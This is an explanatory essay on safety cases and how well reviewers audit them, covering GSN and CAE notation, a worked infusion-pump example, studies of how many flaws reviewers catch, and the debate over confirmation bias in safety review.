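# Who can audit a safety argument, and how reviewer expertise affects what the audit is worth

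## What is a safety argument, and what does checking one involve?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Usually the organisation that builds or runs the system writes it, and somebody else has to accept it before the system goes into service. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways and suppliers of military equipment have written safety cases for decades. Makers of some medical devices now write them too, and developers of the most capable AI models have begun to publish similar documents. The safety argument is the reasoning in a safety case that connects test results and analyses to the claim of safety, and a collection of test reports without it is not a safety case.

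The UK Ministry of Defence wants a safety case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of the ministry's online safety guidance, quotes this phrase from the ministry's standard. All three words presuppose a reader, since a document can be comprehensible to some people and not others, and an invalid argument can look valid until someone with the right knowledge reads it.

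### Where the practice came from

The British nuclear industry began using safety cases in the 1950s, after the Windscale reactor accident of 1957, and a 1965 law made them compulsory. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, traces the wider idea to a government committee under Lord Robens, which argued in 1972 that whoever creates a risk should control it, and that the law should set goals and leave the methods to industry. In 1974 an explosion at the Flixborough chemical plant killed 28 people. The European Community began to require a "safety report" from hazardous sites after a chemical plant at Seveso, Italy, released a large quantity of dioxin. In 1988 an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people, and Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry, recommended safety cases for the whole offshore oil industry.

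Railways, like oil and nuclear power, developed safety cases after inquiries into their own failures, according to the Health Foundation's *A proactive approach to safety management*. In its revised standard of January 2005, the defence ministry stopped mandating specific processes and asked suppliers for explicit arguments instead, as Hamilton describes in *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards*.

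According to Rushby, reportable accidents in the UK offshore industry fell by more than 75% within a decade of the reform. But other things also changed after Piper Alpha, so this figure doesn't show how much of the drop was due to safety cases. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call the evidence for the value of safety cases "poor".

The reform certainly changed the reader's job. Under an old-style rule, such as one requiring rivet holes to be drilled rather than punched, an inspector looks at the holes. Under a safety case, the developer chooses which evidence to offer, and the reader has to judge whether it is enough. For a long time readers also had to find the argument first, because early safety cases were written as narratives. Three researchers who studied industrial examples in 1995 reported that they always had to annotate and cross-reference the text to extract the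 argument.

### Claims, evidence and the steps between them

That frustration led to two notations in the 1990s. Researchers at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), and the consultancy Adelard developed Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE). Both represent the argument as a diagram headed by the top-level claim, which is the statement the whole case is meant to establish.

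Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* defines a claim as a statement that a reader can assess as true or false, such as "Unit testing is complete". Narrower claims below each claim support it, and the evidence, such as test results, analyses and field records, is at the bottom. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines GSN, in which a claim is a "goal" in a rectangle and a reference to evidence is a "solution" in a circle. A "strategy", in a parallelogram, explains how the lower goals support the upper one. Other symbols mark unsupported assumptions and the context in which a claim holds. CAE has much the same parts, but its arrows point up towards the claim instead of down. CAE users tend to write out the justification for each step at length, while GSN users rely more on the shape of the diagram to convey it.

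Rushby distinguishes reasoning steps, which go from narrower claims to a broader one, from evidential steps, which go from evidence to a claim about the world. The two can fail in different ways, and a tidy diagram prevents neither kind of failure. As SCSC concedes, GSN only documents an argument that somebody asserts, and drawing the diagram does not make the argument true.

### A pump that "will not deliver a fatal overdose"

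An invented infusion pump will serve as an example. Infusion pumps push fluid, usually a drug, into a patient at a controlled rate. This one gives a strong painkiller on a hospital ward, as a steady background flow plus an extra dose, called a bolus, whenever the patient presses a button. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that makers of such pumps submit a safety case, in its guidance *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014). All the hazards below have counterparts in that guidance's tables.

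The manufacturer's top-level claim is that the pump will not deliver a fatal overdose. Its strategy is to list the hazards and deal with them one at a time.

| Hazard | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Free flow: a valve breaks and gravity drains the bag into the patient | Free flow will not cause a fatal overdose | In 500 bench tests, an alarm sounded within two seconds of free flow |
| Keying error: a nurse strikes a key twice and enters 55 instead of 5 | A mis-keyed dose will reach a patient less than once in 100,000 programmings | On a simulated ward, nurses programmed 300 doses and the pump delivered no wrong one |
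| Repeated boluses: the patient presses the button again and again | The pump refuses a second bolus for ten minutes after the first | In 1,000 tests of the bolus timer, the pump refused every early request |

The manufacturer infers the top-level claim from these three claims. The table has four flaws, although it looks respectable and every figure in it is accurate. The flaws require different things from a reader.

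The free-flow alarm sounded in all 500 tests, but an alarm does not stop the drug. The claim follows only if somebody hears the alarm, reaches the bed and clamps the line in time, and the manufacturer has given no evidence that anyone will. A reader who has never seen a pump can catch this gap by asking whether the claim could be false even if the evidence is true. This takes argument expertise, which is skill in judging whether premises are relevant to a conclusion and sufficient for it.

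SCSC and Rushby disagree about how strict to be about such steps, though the alarm step fails by either standard. SCSC treats safety arguments as generally inductive, meaning that good premises make the conclusion probable but never certain, and warns reviewers not to seek unattainable proof. Rushby would require every reasoning step to be deductive, so that true premises guarantee the conclusion and the only remaining doubt is about the evidence. Otherwise, he argues, reviewers have no clear criterion for passing or failing a step.

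The keying-error evidence is relevant, but there is far too little of it. If the true rate of wrong doses were one in a hundred, the chance of seeing none in 300 independent programmings would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. So the trial rules out, at the usual 95% confidence, only rates above roughly 1%, and the manufacturer has claimed a rate a thousand times lower. Trials alone could support that claim only after about 300,000 programmings without a wrong dose. To see this, a reviewer needs some statistics and perhaps experience of how nurses behave when they know they are being watched.

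The same arithmetic applies to much larger systems. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) calculate in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* that testing alone would take about 115,000 years to show a failure rate of one in a billion per hour, the level that airliners need. The case for an airliner's safety therefore rests on prior reasons to trust the design as well as on tests, and a technical reader would look for similar reasons in the pump's case.

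Now suppose that the manufacturer repaired both steps. A nurse could still hang a bag ten times as concentrated as the one she set the pump for. The valve, keys and timer would all work, and the pump would deliver the correct volume, but with ten times the drug in it. Nobody listed that hazard. A logician might never think of it, but a hospital pharmacist might within a minute, because pharmacists have domain expertise, which is knowledge of the kind of system under review and how it fails. According to SCSC, a reviewer needs "extensive domain knowledge" to notice that something is missing from an argument.

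Real pumps have had gaps of this kind. In *Early Validation of High-level System Requirements with Event Calculus and Answer Set Programming* (2024), researchers translated the published specification of a patient-controlled painkiller pump into logic that a computer could run. The specified pump refuses a bolus if it would bring the total drug delivered over a recent period, such as the last few hours, above a maximum. Shortly after start-up, that period includes time before the pump was running, when the patient received nothing, so several boluses can pass the check. As that time drops out of the period, the background flow continues and the total rises above the maximum. The specification had no overdose protection for the background flow, and its writers confirmed that they had left it out unintentionally.

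Other hazards turn up only in use. FDA's *Infusion Pump Correction* (2026) reports that dropping one model of hospital pump could loosen a cable behind the touchscreen, making the screen register random touches, sometimes with no visible damage to the pump. The manufacturer had reported two serious injuries. FDA had listed dropping a device as a source of physical damage in 2014, so a reviewer's generic checklist would have included it. But the reviewer would need much closer knowledge to connect a drop to a faulty touchscreen when the pump looks intact.

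The remaining flaw concerns the bolus timer, which the manufacturer tested on software version 2.1. The safety case describes that version, but the company's programmers have since rewritten the timer, and the pumps on the ward run version 2.3. Because the safety case describes version 2.1 correctly, a reader needs access to the system to catch the flaw, such as a pump to switch on, the change records, or an engineer who will answer questions. SCSC gives test evidence from an earlier software version as an example of a subtle relevance problem, and FDA recommends that manufacturers trace each control to a check on the final design.

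A product can differ from its documentation because of a manufacturing error as well as a software change. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Plum Solo Precision IV Pump* (2026) covers 13,613 pumps that might not warn a clinician about a dose outside a preset limit, and the agency gave the cause as "Software Design Change". FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Spectrum IQ* (2026) covers pumps that left the company without full testing, including the test of the blocked-line alarm, because of an employee error. Even excellent test results for the design would not have shown whether those particular units worked.

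This fourfold division (argument expertise, technical skill, domain expertise, access) is an informal aid, not an established taxonomy, and the categories overlap. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that any step that works through a list of hazards needs a side-claim that the list is complete, and FDA asks manufacturers to argue for that separately. A reader with only argument expertise can see that the pump's safety case has no such argument, but it takes a pharmacist or a nurse to name the missing hazard. Computer modelling revealed the painkiller pump's gap. A nurse who reads the free-flow claim may also know that staff on a noisy ward learn to ignore alarms, which weakens the claim.

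### Who reads a safety case

The people who might read the pump's safety case differ mainly in which of these four things they have. An internal reviewer works for the manufacturer, has easy access to the change records, and may know the pump very well. SCSC remarks that the people who know a system best are often the hardest to convince of its safety. An independent safety assessor (ISA) is a person or team outside the project who gives a professional opinion on whether the case holds. This goes further than auditing whether the engineers followed their procedures, and it is separate from advising them on the design. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, assessors review the case rather than rebuild it, but they may commission their own analyses.

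A regulator can refuse to accept a safety argument. THIS Institute's *What can safety cases offer for patient safety?* describes a regulator who either grants a licence to operate or asks for further assessment or risk reduction. Regulators may also have evidence that the argument's author lacks. For example, the FDA compares safety arguments with reports of what happened to pumps already on the market. The last group is the affected public, which for the pump means patients, their families and the ward staff. They have the most at stake and may have watched the pump in daily use, but they are unlikely to have seen its test reports.

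SCSC sets out four steps for reviewing the argument itself. In order, the reviewer identifies the claims and evidence, looks for structural faults such as circular reasoning or unsupported claims, checks whether the author has explained enough for a fair judgement, and challenges the argument. An additional audit of the evidence checks whether each cited report exists and supports the claim. The later steps take more effort and domain knowledge than the early ones, some of which software can perform.

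A critical reader produces a list of defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence, or the step between them. Some defeaters contradict a claim directly, such as a report that a keying error killed a patient. Others accept the evidence but give a reason to doubt that the claim follows from it. In SCSC's example, a driver doing 80 mph is presumably breaking the speed limit, but that inference fails if the road is private. "The alarm does not stop the flow" is a defeater of this second kind. Rushby likens defeaters to hazards, because they are the ways an argument can go wrong, and suggests that reviewers look for them step by step, as engineers look for hazards. A counter-case is more ambitious. It is a structured argument that the system is not safe, or that the safety case does not show that it is.

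The hunt is hard because of confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, notice and credit what supports a belief one already holds. An engineer who is sure that the pump is safe reads "500 tests" in the free-flow row, feels reassured, and moves on. The best remedy Rushby can offer is vigorous examination by several reviewers with different points of view. His main worry about safety cases written from scratch for a single system is that they may never get such examination, because the regulator may be the only reader besides the developers.

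## How many of the flaws do reviewers find?

Rushby recommends using several reviewers with different points of view because any one of them is likely to miss something. Researchers have hardly measured how much a single reviewer of a safety case misses, or how much of that another reviewer catches. The most direct evidence comes from *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), in which Greenwell, Knight and colleagues compared two people's readings of the same three safety cases.

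### Two readers and three safety cases

A fallacy is an error of reasoning, such as supporting a claim with an irrelevant premise. Greenwell and colleagues had analysed several accidents, including an airliner crash that a faulty altitude-warning system helped cause, and suspected that fallacies were common in safety arguments. They collected eight published arguments and chose three that people could follow without expert knowledge of the field.

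The two readers had co-written the paper. Both had at least a basic knowledge of fallacies from philosophy, which gave them some expertise in argument, but they had no special expertise in the domain. Working separately, they highlighted each passage where the reasoning looked faulty and wrote a note on the problem. They then pooled their notes and decided together which ones described real fallacies. They judged only the reasoning, not whether the systems were safe.

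Two of the cases came from Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic. One supported a plan to let aircraft fly with less vertical distance between them, and the other was a preliminary case for the whole of European airspace. The third case was for a proposed radioactive waste store in the Opalinus Clay, a rock formation in Switzerland.

| Safety case | Pages read | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Distinct fallacies |
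|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced vertical separation | 9 | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Whole airspace | 2 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |
| Opalinus Clay | 22 | 3 (one later withdrawn) | 0 | 0 | 2 |

In the separation case, the two reviewers found 29 fallacies between them and agreed on four. Each flagged two passages for ambiguous or misleading language, with no overlap. The most common fault was evidence that didn't support the claim directly above it. For example, the case has four premises for the claim that there is enough evidence that the design of flight-crew training is valid. Only one is about validity. The other three are that various parts of the training have a specification, which is no reason to think the training is good.

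The two reviewers agreed more often on the airspace case. It contained two arguments that the whole airspace was safe, and both reviewers noticed that neither argument covered what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to a colleague in the next region. This omission is similar to the wrong drug bag in the pump example, and it shows that a reader without much domain expertise can sometimes find a missing hazard.

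Both reviewers found the Opalinus Clay case the most compelling of the three. Reviewer B found nothing wrong in 22 pages. Reviewer A objected that a panel of experts had chosen which uncertainties to study and that the case didn't discuss the scenarios they had rejected. Reviewer A also objected that the case gave no evidence for its claim that its treatment of uncertainty was conservative. A regulator who received only reviewer B's report could not have told whether the argument was sound or the reviewer had missed its weaknesses.

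Reviewer A had more background in logic and argumentation, and found five types of fallacy in the separation case, while reviewer B found three. Greenwell and colleagues suggest that the background may explain the difference. With only two reviewers, the cause could equally be temperament or how hard each of them looked. Reviewer B also reported more fallacies in raw total, 18 to reviewer A's 15. The reason lies in what each reviewer counted, which also affects any estimate of what they missed.

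### Estimating what both reviewers missed

Greenwell and colleagues used two reviewers to get a fuller list of fallacies, but didn't estimate how many were still missing. Their tallies allow a rough estimate by capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count the fish in a lake. An ecologist nets some fish, marks them and puts them back, then later nets a second batch. If half of the second batch is marked, the first batch was probably about half of the fish in the lake.

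With reviewers, the "marked" flaws are the ones that reviewer A reported. Suppose that reviewer A finds *a* flaws, reviewer B finds *b*, and *m* flaws are on both lists. Reviewer B has then found a share *m*/*a* of reviewer A's flaws. If reviewer B found the same share of all *N* flaws in the document, then *b* = *N* × *m*/*a*, and so

*N* = *a* × *b* / *m*.

In the airspace case, reviewer B found 4 of reviewer A's 10 fallacies, or 40%. If reviewer B's 8 fallacies are also 40% of all the fallacies, the total is 8 / 0.4 = 20. The reviewers found 14 distinct fallacies between them, so they missed about 6. On this estimate, reviewer A found half of the fallacies and the two reviewers together found 70%.

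These numbers are so small that one judgement can change the estimate a lot. If the reviewers had matched on three fallacies instead of four, the estimate would be about 27 in total and 12 unseen. If they had matched on five, it would be 16 in total and 3 unseen.

The same formula gives a far worse result for the separation case, but it overestimates the total. It gives 15 × 18 / 4, or about 68 fallacies, of which the reviewers would have missed 39. However, 15 of the fallacies on their joint list are repetitions of a single faulty inference. Reviewer B flagged it every time, while reviewer A flagged it four times and then chose to ignore it. The formula counts the other 11 instances as misses by reviewer A, who had effectively already found them.

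Two ways of correcting for this give different estimates. If reviewer A had flagged every repetition, reviewer A's total would be 26 and the overlap 15, which gives 26 × 18 / 15, or about 31 fallacies, with only 2 unseen. If the repeated inference is instead counted as one flaw, reviewer A found 12 flaws and reviewer B found 4, with only one in common. The estimate is then 48 flaws, of which they found 15 and missed 33. This second estimate is very unreliable because it depends on a single match, and one more would halve it. Counting distinct flaws does explain the puzzle about the totals, since reviewer A found three times as many as reviewer B.

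Capture-recapture works only if several conditions hold, and most of them are doubtful here:

- The flaws must be things that one can count and match. In a safety argument, people can disagree about whether two notes describe the same flaw, as well as about how often to count a repeated one.
- Every item on the lists must be a real flaw. Reviewer A withdrew one of three in the Opalinus Clay case, and mistaken flags that only one person raises push the estimate up.
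- One reviewer's finds must not predict the other's. Obvious flaws attract both reviewers, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. If each reviewer has a speciality, the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high. In the airspace case both reviewers saw the problem of handovers between regions, but only reviewer A reported any irrelevant premises, and reported four.
- Each flaw must be within reach of both reviewers. An out-of-date test report, or a hazard that only a pharmacist would think of, had no chance of appearing on either list.

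The last condition matters most for an audit. The estimate of six unseen fallacies in the airspace case covers only flaws that readers like these two might have found but didn't, and excludes those that take domain expertise or access to the system to find. When the reviewers' findings don't overlap, as in the Opalinus Clay case, the formula gives no estimate.

### When editors plant the errors

Medical editors have several times planted errors in research papers and sent the papers out for peer review, in which other researchers assess a paper before a journal accepts it. Because the editors knew how many errors each paper contained, they didn't have to estimate the number.

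In 1998 Fiona Godlee and two colleagues at the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, reported an experiment in which they inserted eight errors into a paper and sent it to 420 potential reviewers, of whom 221 replied. The median reviewer reported two errors. Nobody reported more than five, and 16% reported none. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor asking reviewers to sign their reports changed the count. Baxt and colleagues ran a similar test the same year with a fictitious manuscript. According to *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers*, 68% of their reviewers did not realise that the results failed to support the conclusions, which is the error most like a broken step in a safety argument.

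The largest experiment also tested whether training helps. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, took three published reports of randomised trials and put nine major and five minor errors into each. About 600 *BMJ* reviewers agreed to take part. Some attended a full-day workshop, some received a self-teaching package, and the rest had no training. Everyone reviewed one paper at the start, a second paper two to three months after the training, and the third about six months after it.

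*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter et al., 2008) reports that reviewers found an average of 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the nine major errors in each of three papers, or roughly 30%. They most often caught biased randomisation, a flaw in how the trial assigned people to groups. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection mentioned it, against fewer than 40% of the others. Reviewers were especially poor at finding errors concerning the study's context.

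Training helped a little, but only briefly. On the first paper after training, untrained reviewers found 2.13 major errors on average, workshop attenders 2.96 and self-taught reviewers 3.14. By the last paper the gap had narrowed, and it was no longer statistically significant after Schroter and colleagues adjusted for earlier performance and multiple testing. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* pools ten trials of reviewer training, but only one measured error detection. In that trial, trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine errors on average and untrained reviewers found 2.7, and Cochrane has little confidence in that result.

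Longer education may improve reviewing more. Schroter and colleagues cite observational research in which people with extended training in epidemiology and statistics reviewed better, although they may also differ in other ways. In a study by Callaham, reviewers whom editors rated highly reported twice as many flaws in a fictitious manuscript as those rated poorly. How often reviewers recommended acceptance was a poor predictor of how many flaws they found.

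Reviewers also miss many flaws in real manuscripts, not just planted errors. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, two specialists determined which of nine items each of 119 manuscripts reported adequately. The journals' usual reviewers classified an average of 5.03 of the nine items correctly, while random guessing would average 4.5. Early-career reviewers with an online checklist averaged 6.39. They caught about 84% of the inadequate items, compared with 19% for the usual reviewers, but they also wrongly faulted 37% of the adequate ones, compared with 20%.

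These counts include only the errors that reviewers wrote down, and reviewers may have noticed more. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, received the *BMJ*'s paper with eight errors. She recalls replying that it was probably beyond repair, listing three fatal flaws, and offering to look more closely if the editors wanted a fuller list, but they never asked. She suspects that many others did the same, in which case the experiment measured how many errors reviewers listed more than how many they could see. Schroter and colleagues accept that some of their reviewers may have stopped once they had enough reason to reject the paper. Their untrained reviewers reported barely two of the nine major errors in the middle paper, but 76% of them still correctly recommended rejection.

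### How far the comparison carries

Stopping early is sensible when reviewing for a journal, which can reject the paper, but it is more dangerous when reviewing a safety case. If a regulator sends the case back for more work, the developer will fix the flaws the reviewer listed, and any that the reviewer saw no need to mention may remain in the next version.

An assessor of a safety case has some advantages over a journal's reviewer. Schroter's reviewers were unpaid, had three weeks, and knew the papers were part of a study. An assessor may spend far longer on one case, question the engineers and commission new analyses. But a safety case is also harder to read. Schroter and colleagues describe their papers as straightforward, and there is a widely accepted list of ways a randomised trial can go wrong. A safety case can run to hundreds of pages, and its writers may assume that the reviewer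 knows as much about the system as the developers do, according to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), a paper on automating safety case review.

So the 30% figure should not be applied to safety cases. But competent people reading documents in their own field routinely fail to report most of the serious errors, and reviewers of longer, less standardised documents probably do too. A safety case that has passed one review may therefore easily contain serious flaws.

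Reviewers' criticisms also overlap little in both settings. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists assess 2,960 separate criticisms from reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. On average, one human reviewer raised 25.8% of the points that another had raised. The corresponding figures were 22% and 27% in Greenwell's separation case, and 50% and 40% in the airspace case.

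Some criticisms are wrong or trivial, so a low overlap doesn't mean that each reviewer missed three quarters of the real problems. Even the best-rated human reviewer of each paper scored only 48.2% on Kim and colleagues' combined measure of whether criticisms were correct, significant and well supported. The low overlap still supports Rushby's case for several reviewers. If each of three reviewers found a random third of the errors, together they would find about 70%. The gain would be smaller if many reviewers found some errors, such as biased randomisation, and hardly any found others.

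Reviewers who think alike add even less. Kim and colleagues also tested three AI reviewers, which shared far more points with one another than human reviewers did (21.0% against 3.1%, on a different measure of overlap from the one above). A capture-recapture estimate of the total number of flaws from two such reviewers would probably be too low, because they tend to miss the same flaws.

Reviewers might disagree about a paper's flaws and still agree on the verdict, as most of Schroter's reviewers did for some very bad papers. Agreement on the verdict is less certain for better papers. Kim and colleagues describe two experiments at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in which two committees independently judged the same submissions. In both 2014 and 2021, one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

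No controlled study appears to have given expert reviewers a safety case with known flaws and counted how many they found. Greenwell and colleagues planned similar trials, in which students and professional engineers would look for fallacious arguments, to test whether the list of 33 fallacies in their paper improved the reviewers' accuracy.

*Inspection Guidelines to Identify Security Design Flaws*, a 2019 study of software security, has a design that could be used to test reviewers of safety cases. The experimenters listed 48 security flaws and let each participant work through the documents alone, with no strict time limit. They measured recall (the share of the real flaws that a participant reported), precision (the share of reported flaws that were real) and correct finds per hour. Precision matters because a reviewer who objects to everything will have perfect recall. Before such a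 test, experts would have to agree on what the safety case's flaws are, and Greenwell's two reviewers needed a discussion to agree on that even for their own notes.

### Do safety cases work at all?

Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 practitioners and found that review is among the most common ways they gain confidence in a safety case, but nobody has measured the error rate of review. Nobody has convincingly shown, either, that writing safety cases makes systems safer than spending the same money on something else.

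Habli and colleagues say the evidence for the value of safety cases is sparse and poor. The main work is a NASA report by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2017), *Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"*. ("Assurance case" is the general term for a structured argument about safety, security or another property.) The report draws on a literature review, which found very little systematic research, and on interviews with practitioners about their own experience. Habli and colleagues describe accounts of large projects that used safety cases as "little more than detailed anecdotes", and the projects differ too much for useful comparison.

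Interviews can reveal what practitioners believe and why. Researchers knew little even about that in 2018, when *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* reported interviews with nine practitioners. But users' satisfaction is weak evidence of a benefit. After Schroter's workshop, 81% of the reviewers who answered a question about its effect expected their reviews to improve, but the measured improvement was slight and short-lived. Habli and colleagues similarly argue that practitioners' enthusiasm for safety cases shows, at the very least, that producing one gives engineers the impression that it was worthwhile.

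Rinehart and colleagues drew seven claims about assurance cases from the literature and interviews, including that they are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone, organise information better, allocate responsibility more clearly and offer an efficient route to certification. None of the seven concerns how many flaws a reviewer catches. Habli and colleagues consider the claims too broad to test as they stand. They want researchers to work out how a safety case is supposed to change what engineers do, then compare that account with rival ones. Some of the rival accounts should be unfavourable to safety cases. For instance, money spent on a safety case may come out of the budget for another safety activity, and some critics think it would be better spent on detailed, industry-specific rules.

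Habli and colleagues sketch a study of aircraft software that would compare a safety case in GSN with a detailed hazard log and with the ordinary records that an aviation software standard requires. Researchers would ask whether engineers came to better understand how software failures contribute to hazards, then count software-related safety events over five years of operation. Habli and colleagues think a more rigorous argument might make little difference for a conventional braking system but reduce accidents and near misses for an unmanned aircraft that taxis by itself. They concede that the study would be expensive and that no manager is likely to approve doing the same safety work twice just to compare the results. Companies also rarely publish their safety cases. Closely observing real projects is more practical, though it gives weaker evidence of cause and effect.

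Research on safety cases might find that they help only when developers expect a regulator to review them rigorously. If so, a count of the flaws that reviewers report would understate the value of review, because developers would have removed some flaws before any reviewer saw the document.

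## How much do a reviewer's prior beliefs affect the verdict?

A regulator who already thinks a system is safe may review its safety case less rigorously. In experiments, scientists, journal reviewers and members of the public have been easier on arguments whose conclusions they liked, sometimes by a wide margin. Nobody appears to have measured the effect in people who review safety cases, and safety engineers disagree about how serious it is in safety reviews.

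### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is the best-known critic of safety cases. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she defines a safety case narrowly, as an argument for why a system is safe, and worries mainly about how the goal of showing safety affects the people who pursue it. In her lecture slides *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she says that an author can always construct such an argument and find some evidence for it, even if the system is dangerous. Because of confirmation bias, an engineer asked to show that a pump is safe will tend to collect the tests it passed, even without intending to deceive anyone.

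Leveson concludes that regulators should not certify a system based on an argument for its safety, and that engineers should instead try to show that it is unsafe. Her method of hazard analysis starts from the unsafe things a system might do and works back to their possible causes. A team with no stake in a US missile defence system used this method to look for ways the system could launch a missile by accident. They found so many that testing and deployment stopped for six months, and in many of these scenarios every component was working as intended. The result is impressive, but Leveson developed the method herself and doesn't compare the team with one that reviewed a safety case for the same system.

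Leveson's objection applies to reviewers as well as authors. In 2014 Andrew Rae, a contributor to a mailing list for safety engineers, summarised it as a worry that regulators adopt the mindset of the people presenting the evidence when they should act as adversaries. Leveson also points to the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire in flight after a safety review. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the review had produced a large amount of paper.

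Some supporters of safety cases agree that confirmation bias is a risk. Habli and colleagues call the risk credible, though they reject the complaint that developers only ever write safety cases at the end of a project. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists the bias among the problems with current practice and recommends that a safety case also examine why the system might be unsafe.

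### What her critics replied

Peter Wilkinson helped develop the offshore safety regimes in Britain and Australia, so he was defending his own work when he answered Leveson. In *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, a review of her paper on the US Chemical Safety Board's website, he agrees that confirmation bias matters. He says this is why both countries insist that a regulator challenge every safety case, and he complains that she pays too little attention to the regulator's role. He adds that prescriptive rules have a similar weakness, because they amount to a promise that whoever follows them will be safe.

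Wilkinson's answer works for biased authors, but for biased reviewers it works only if the regulator doesn't share the bias. His only evidence for this is a remark that British and Australian regulators seemed to have higher status and pay than American ones.

Evidence can overturn what an author expects a safety case to show. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a post to the mailing list, White (2014) described writing a safety case for an emergency door release on a passenger train. An official inquiry into a rail accident had recommended the device, and White expected to show that it made the train safer, but the evidence showed that it increased the overall risk. White conceded that an author could have ignored this evidence, but said an engineer working under prescriptive rules could just as easily ignore a bad test result. The example shows that an author can overcome confirmation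 bias, but not how often this happens, because authors who overlook contrary evidence wouldn't know to report it.

Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld University, doubted that anyone had shown confirmation bias to be a problem for safety cases in particular. Ladkin (2014) argued in the same discussion that because the bias is psychological, Leveson would have to show that it occurs in individual assessors when they read a safety case. Assessors in civil aviation, which some people say does not use safety cases, read much the same kind of document. Ladkin knew of companies that submitted identical material for the same equipment under both the safety-case and civil aviation systems. If reading that material biases assessors, it should do so under both systems.

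This is a good argument against blaming safety cases alone, but reviewers could still be biased everywhere. Ladkin also drew on his own experience. He had seen no systematic bias in the six to twelve professional assessors he worked closely with, or in his students once they had learned the material. But a colleague's bias is hard to see, especially when nobody knows which flaws the colleague missed.

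Ladkin and Leveson disagreed partly about what "confirmation bias" means. Ladkin wanted to reserve the term for cases where people believe something, act on it, experience the world as if it were true, and end up believing it more strongly just because of that. Leveson (2014) replied that psychologists don't define it this way. The standard review of the research, Nickerson's *Confirmation Bias* (1998), supports her. Nickerson uses the term for any seeking or interpreting of evidence in ways partial to an existing belief, an expectation or a hypothesis under consideration, and adds that people usually do this without realising it.

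Ladkin also cited a study as having established that "confirmation bias played no role at all" in people's ability to detect fallacies. It appears to be Tarnoff's 2010 thesis, *An Investigation of the Role of Confirmation Bias*, whose results are less clear-cut. Tarnoff recorded the prior beliefs of 168 undergraduates on three topics, then asked them to identify and explain fallacies about those topics. Neither prior belief nor strength of attitude significantly affected whether students accepted fallacies that suited them, but agreement with the topic had a modest effect. The students also found the task very difficult, and if people miss most fallacies whatever they believe, their beliefs can't make much difference to their scores.

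Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, took the opposite view from Ladkin with equal confidence. He wrote that researchers had shown it to be extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. He ran an experiment to test whether the notation used for a safety argument influences its structure.

BlackBerry QNX's *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* describes how engineers at the software company expressed one argument in two ways. They used Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) because external auditors expected it, and a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of linked probabilities, to convince the company's own safety engineers. The network let them express doubt. For instance, nobody disputed that a team had received training, but the quality of the training was uncertain. An author who has to put a number on that doubt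 may be less likely to pass over it.

Hobbs's experiment, however, concerns how authors structure arguments, so it is not evidence that notation affects how reviewers judge them. A better notation might still help reviewers by leading authors to write more candid arguments.

### Believing that the system is safe

Participants in this debate often conflated three reasons why a reviewer might be too easy on a safety case. A reviewer of the infusion pump from the earlier example might already believe it is safe, perhaps because the hospital has used the previous model for years. A reviewer with no opinion about the pump might follow the manufacturer's framing, checking each hazard in the table and never thinking of the wrong drug bag. Or the reviewer might notice that nobody has shown a nurse will respond to the alarm, but let it pass because the manufacturer has a good reputation and the reviewer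 assumes its engineers know best. There is separate evidence for each reason, with the most for prior belief.

In *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) asked 75 journal reviewers to assess manuscripts that described the same experimental procedure but reported different results. The reviewers were strongly biased against manuscripts whose results contradicted their own theoretical perspective. They also agreed poorly with one another.

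In *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (1993), Jonathan Koehler reported a laboratory experiment with advanced graduate students in the sciences and a survey of practising scientists on both sides of the dispute over extrasensory perception. Both groups judged research reports to be of higher quality when they agreed with the conclusions. Among the students, the effect was larger for those with strong prior beliefs.

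In both of Koehler's studies, prior beliefs influenced general judgements, such as the overall quality of the method, more than specific ones, such as whether the randomisation was adequate. If the same is true of safety cases, a reviewer's judgement that the whole case is "compelling" is more open to bias than their answer to a narrow question about one step.

*Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (EASE, 2010) describes a randomised trial by Emerson and colleagues in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals each assessed one of two versions of a paper. The versions differed only in whether they reported a positive result or no difference between treatments. About 97% of reviewers recommended publishing the positive version, compared with 80% for the other. Reviewers of the positive version also reported about half as many errors, an average of 0.41 against 0.85, and gave the methods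 higher scores, although both versions used the same methods.

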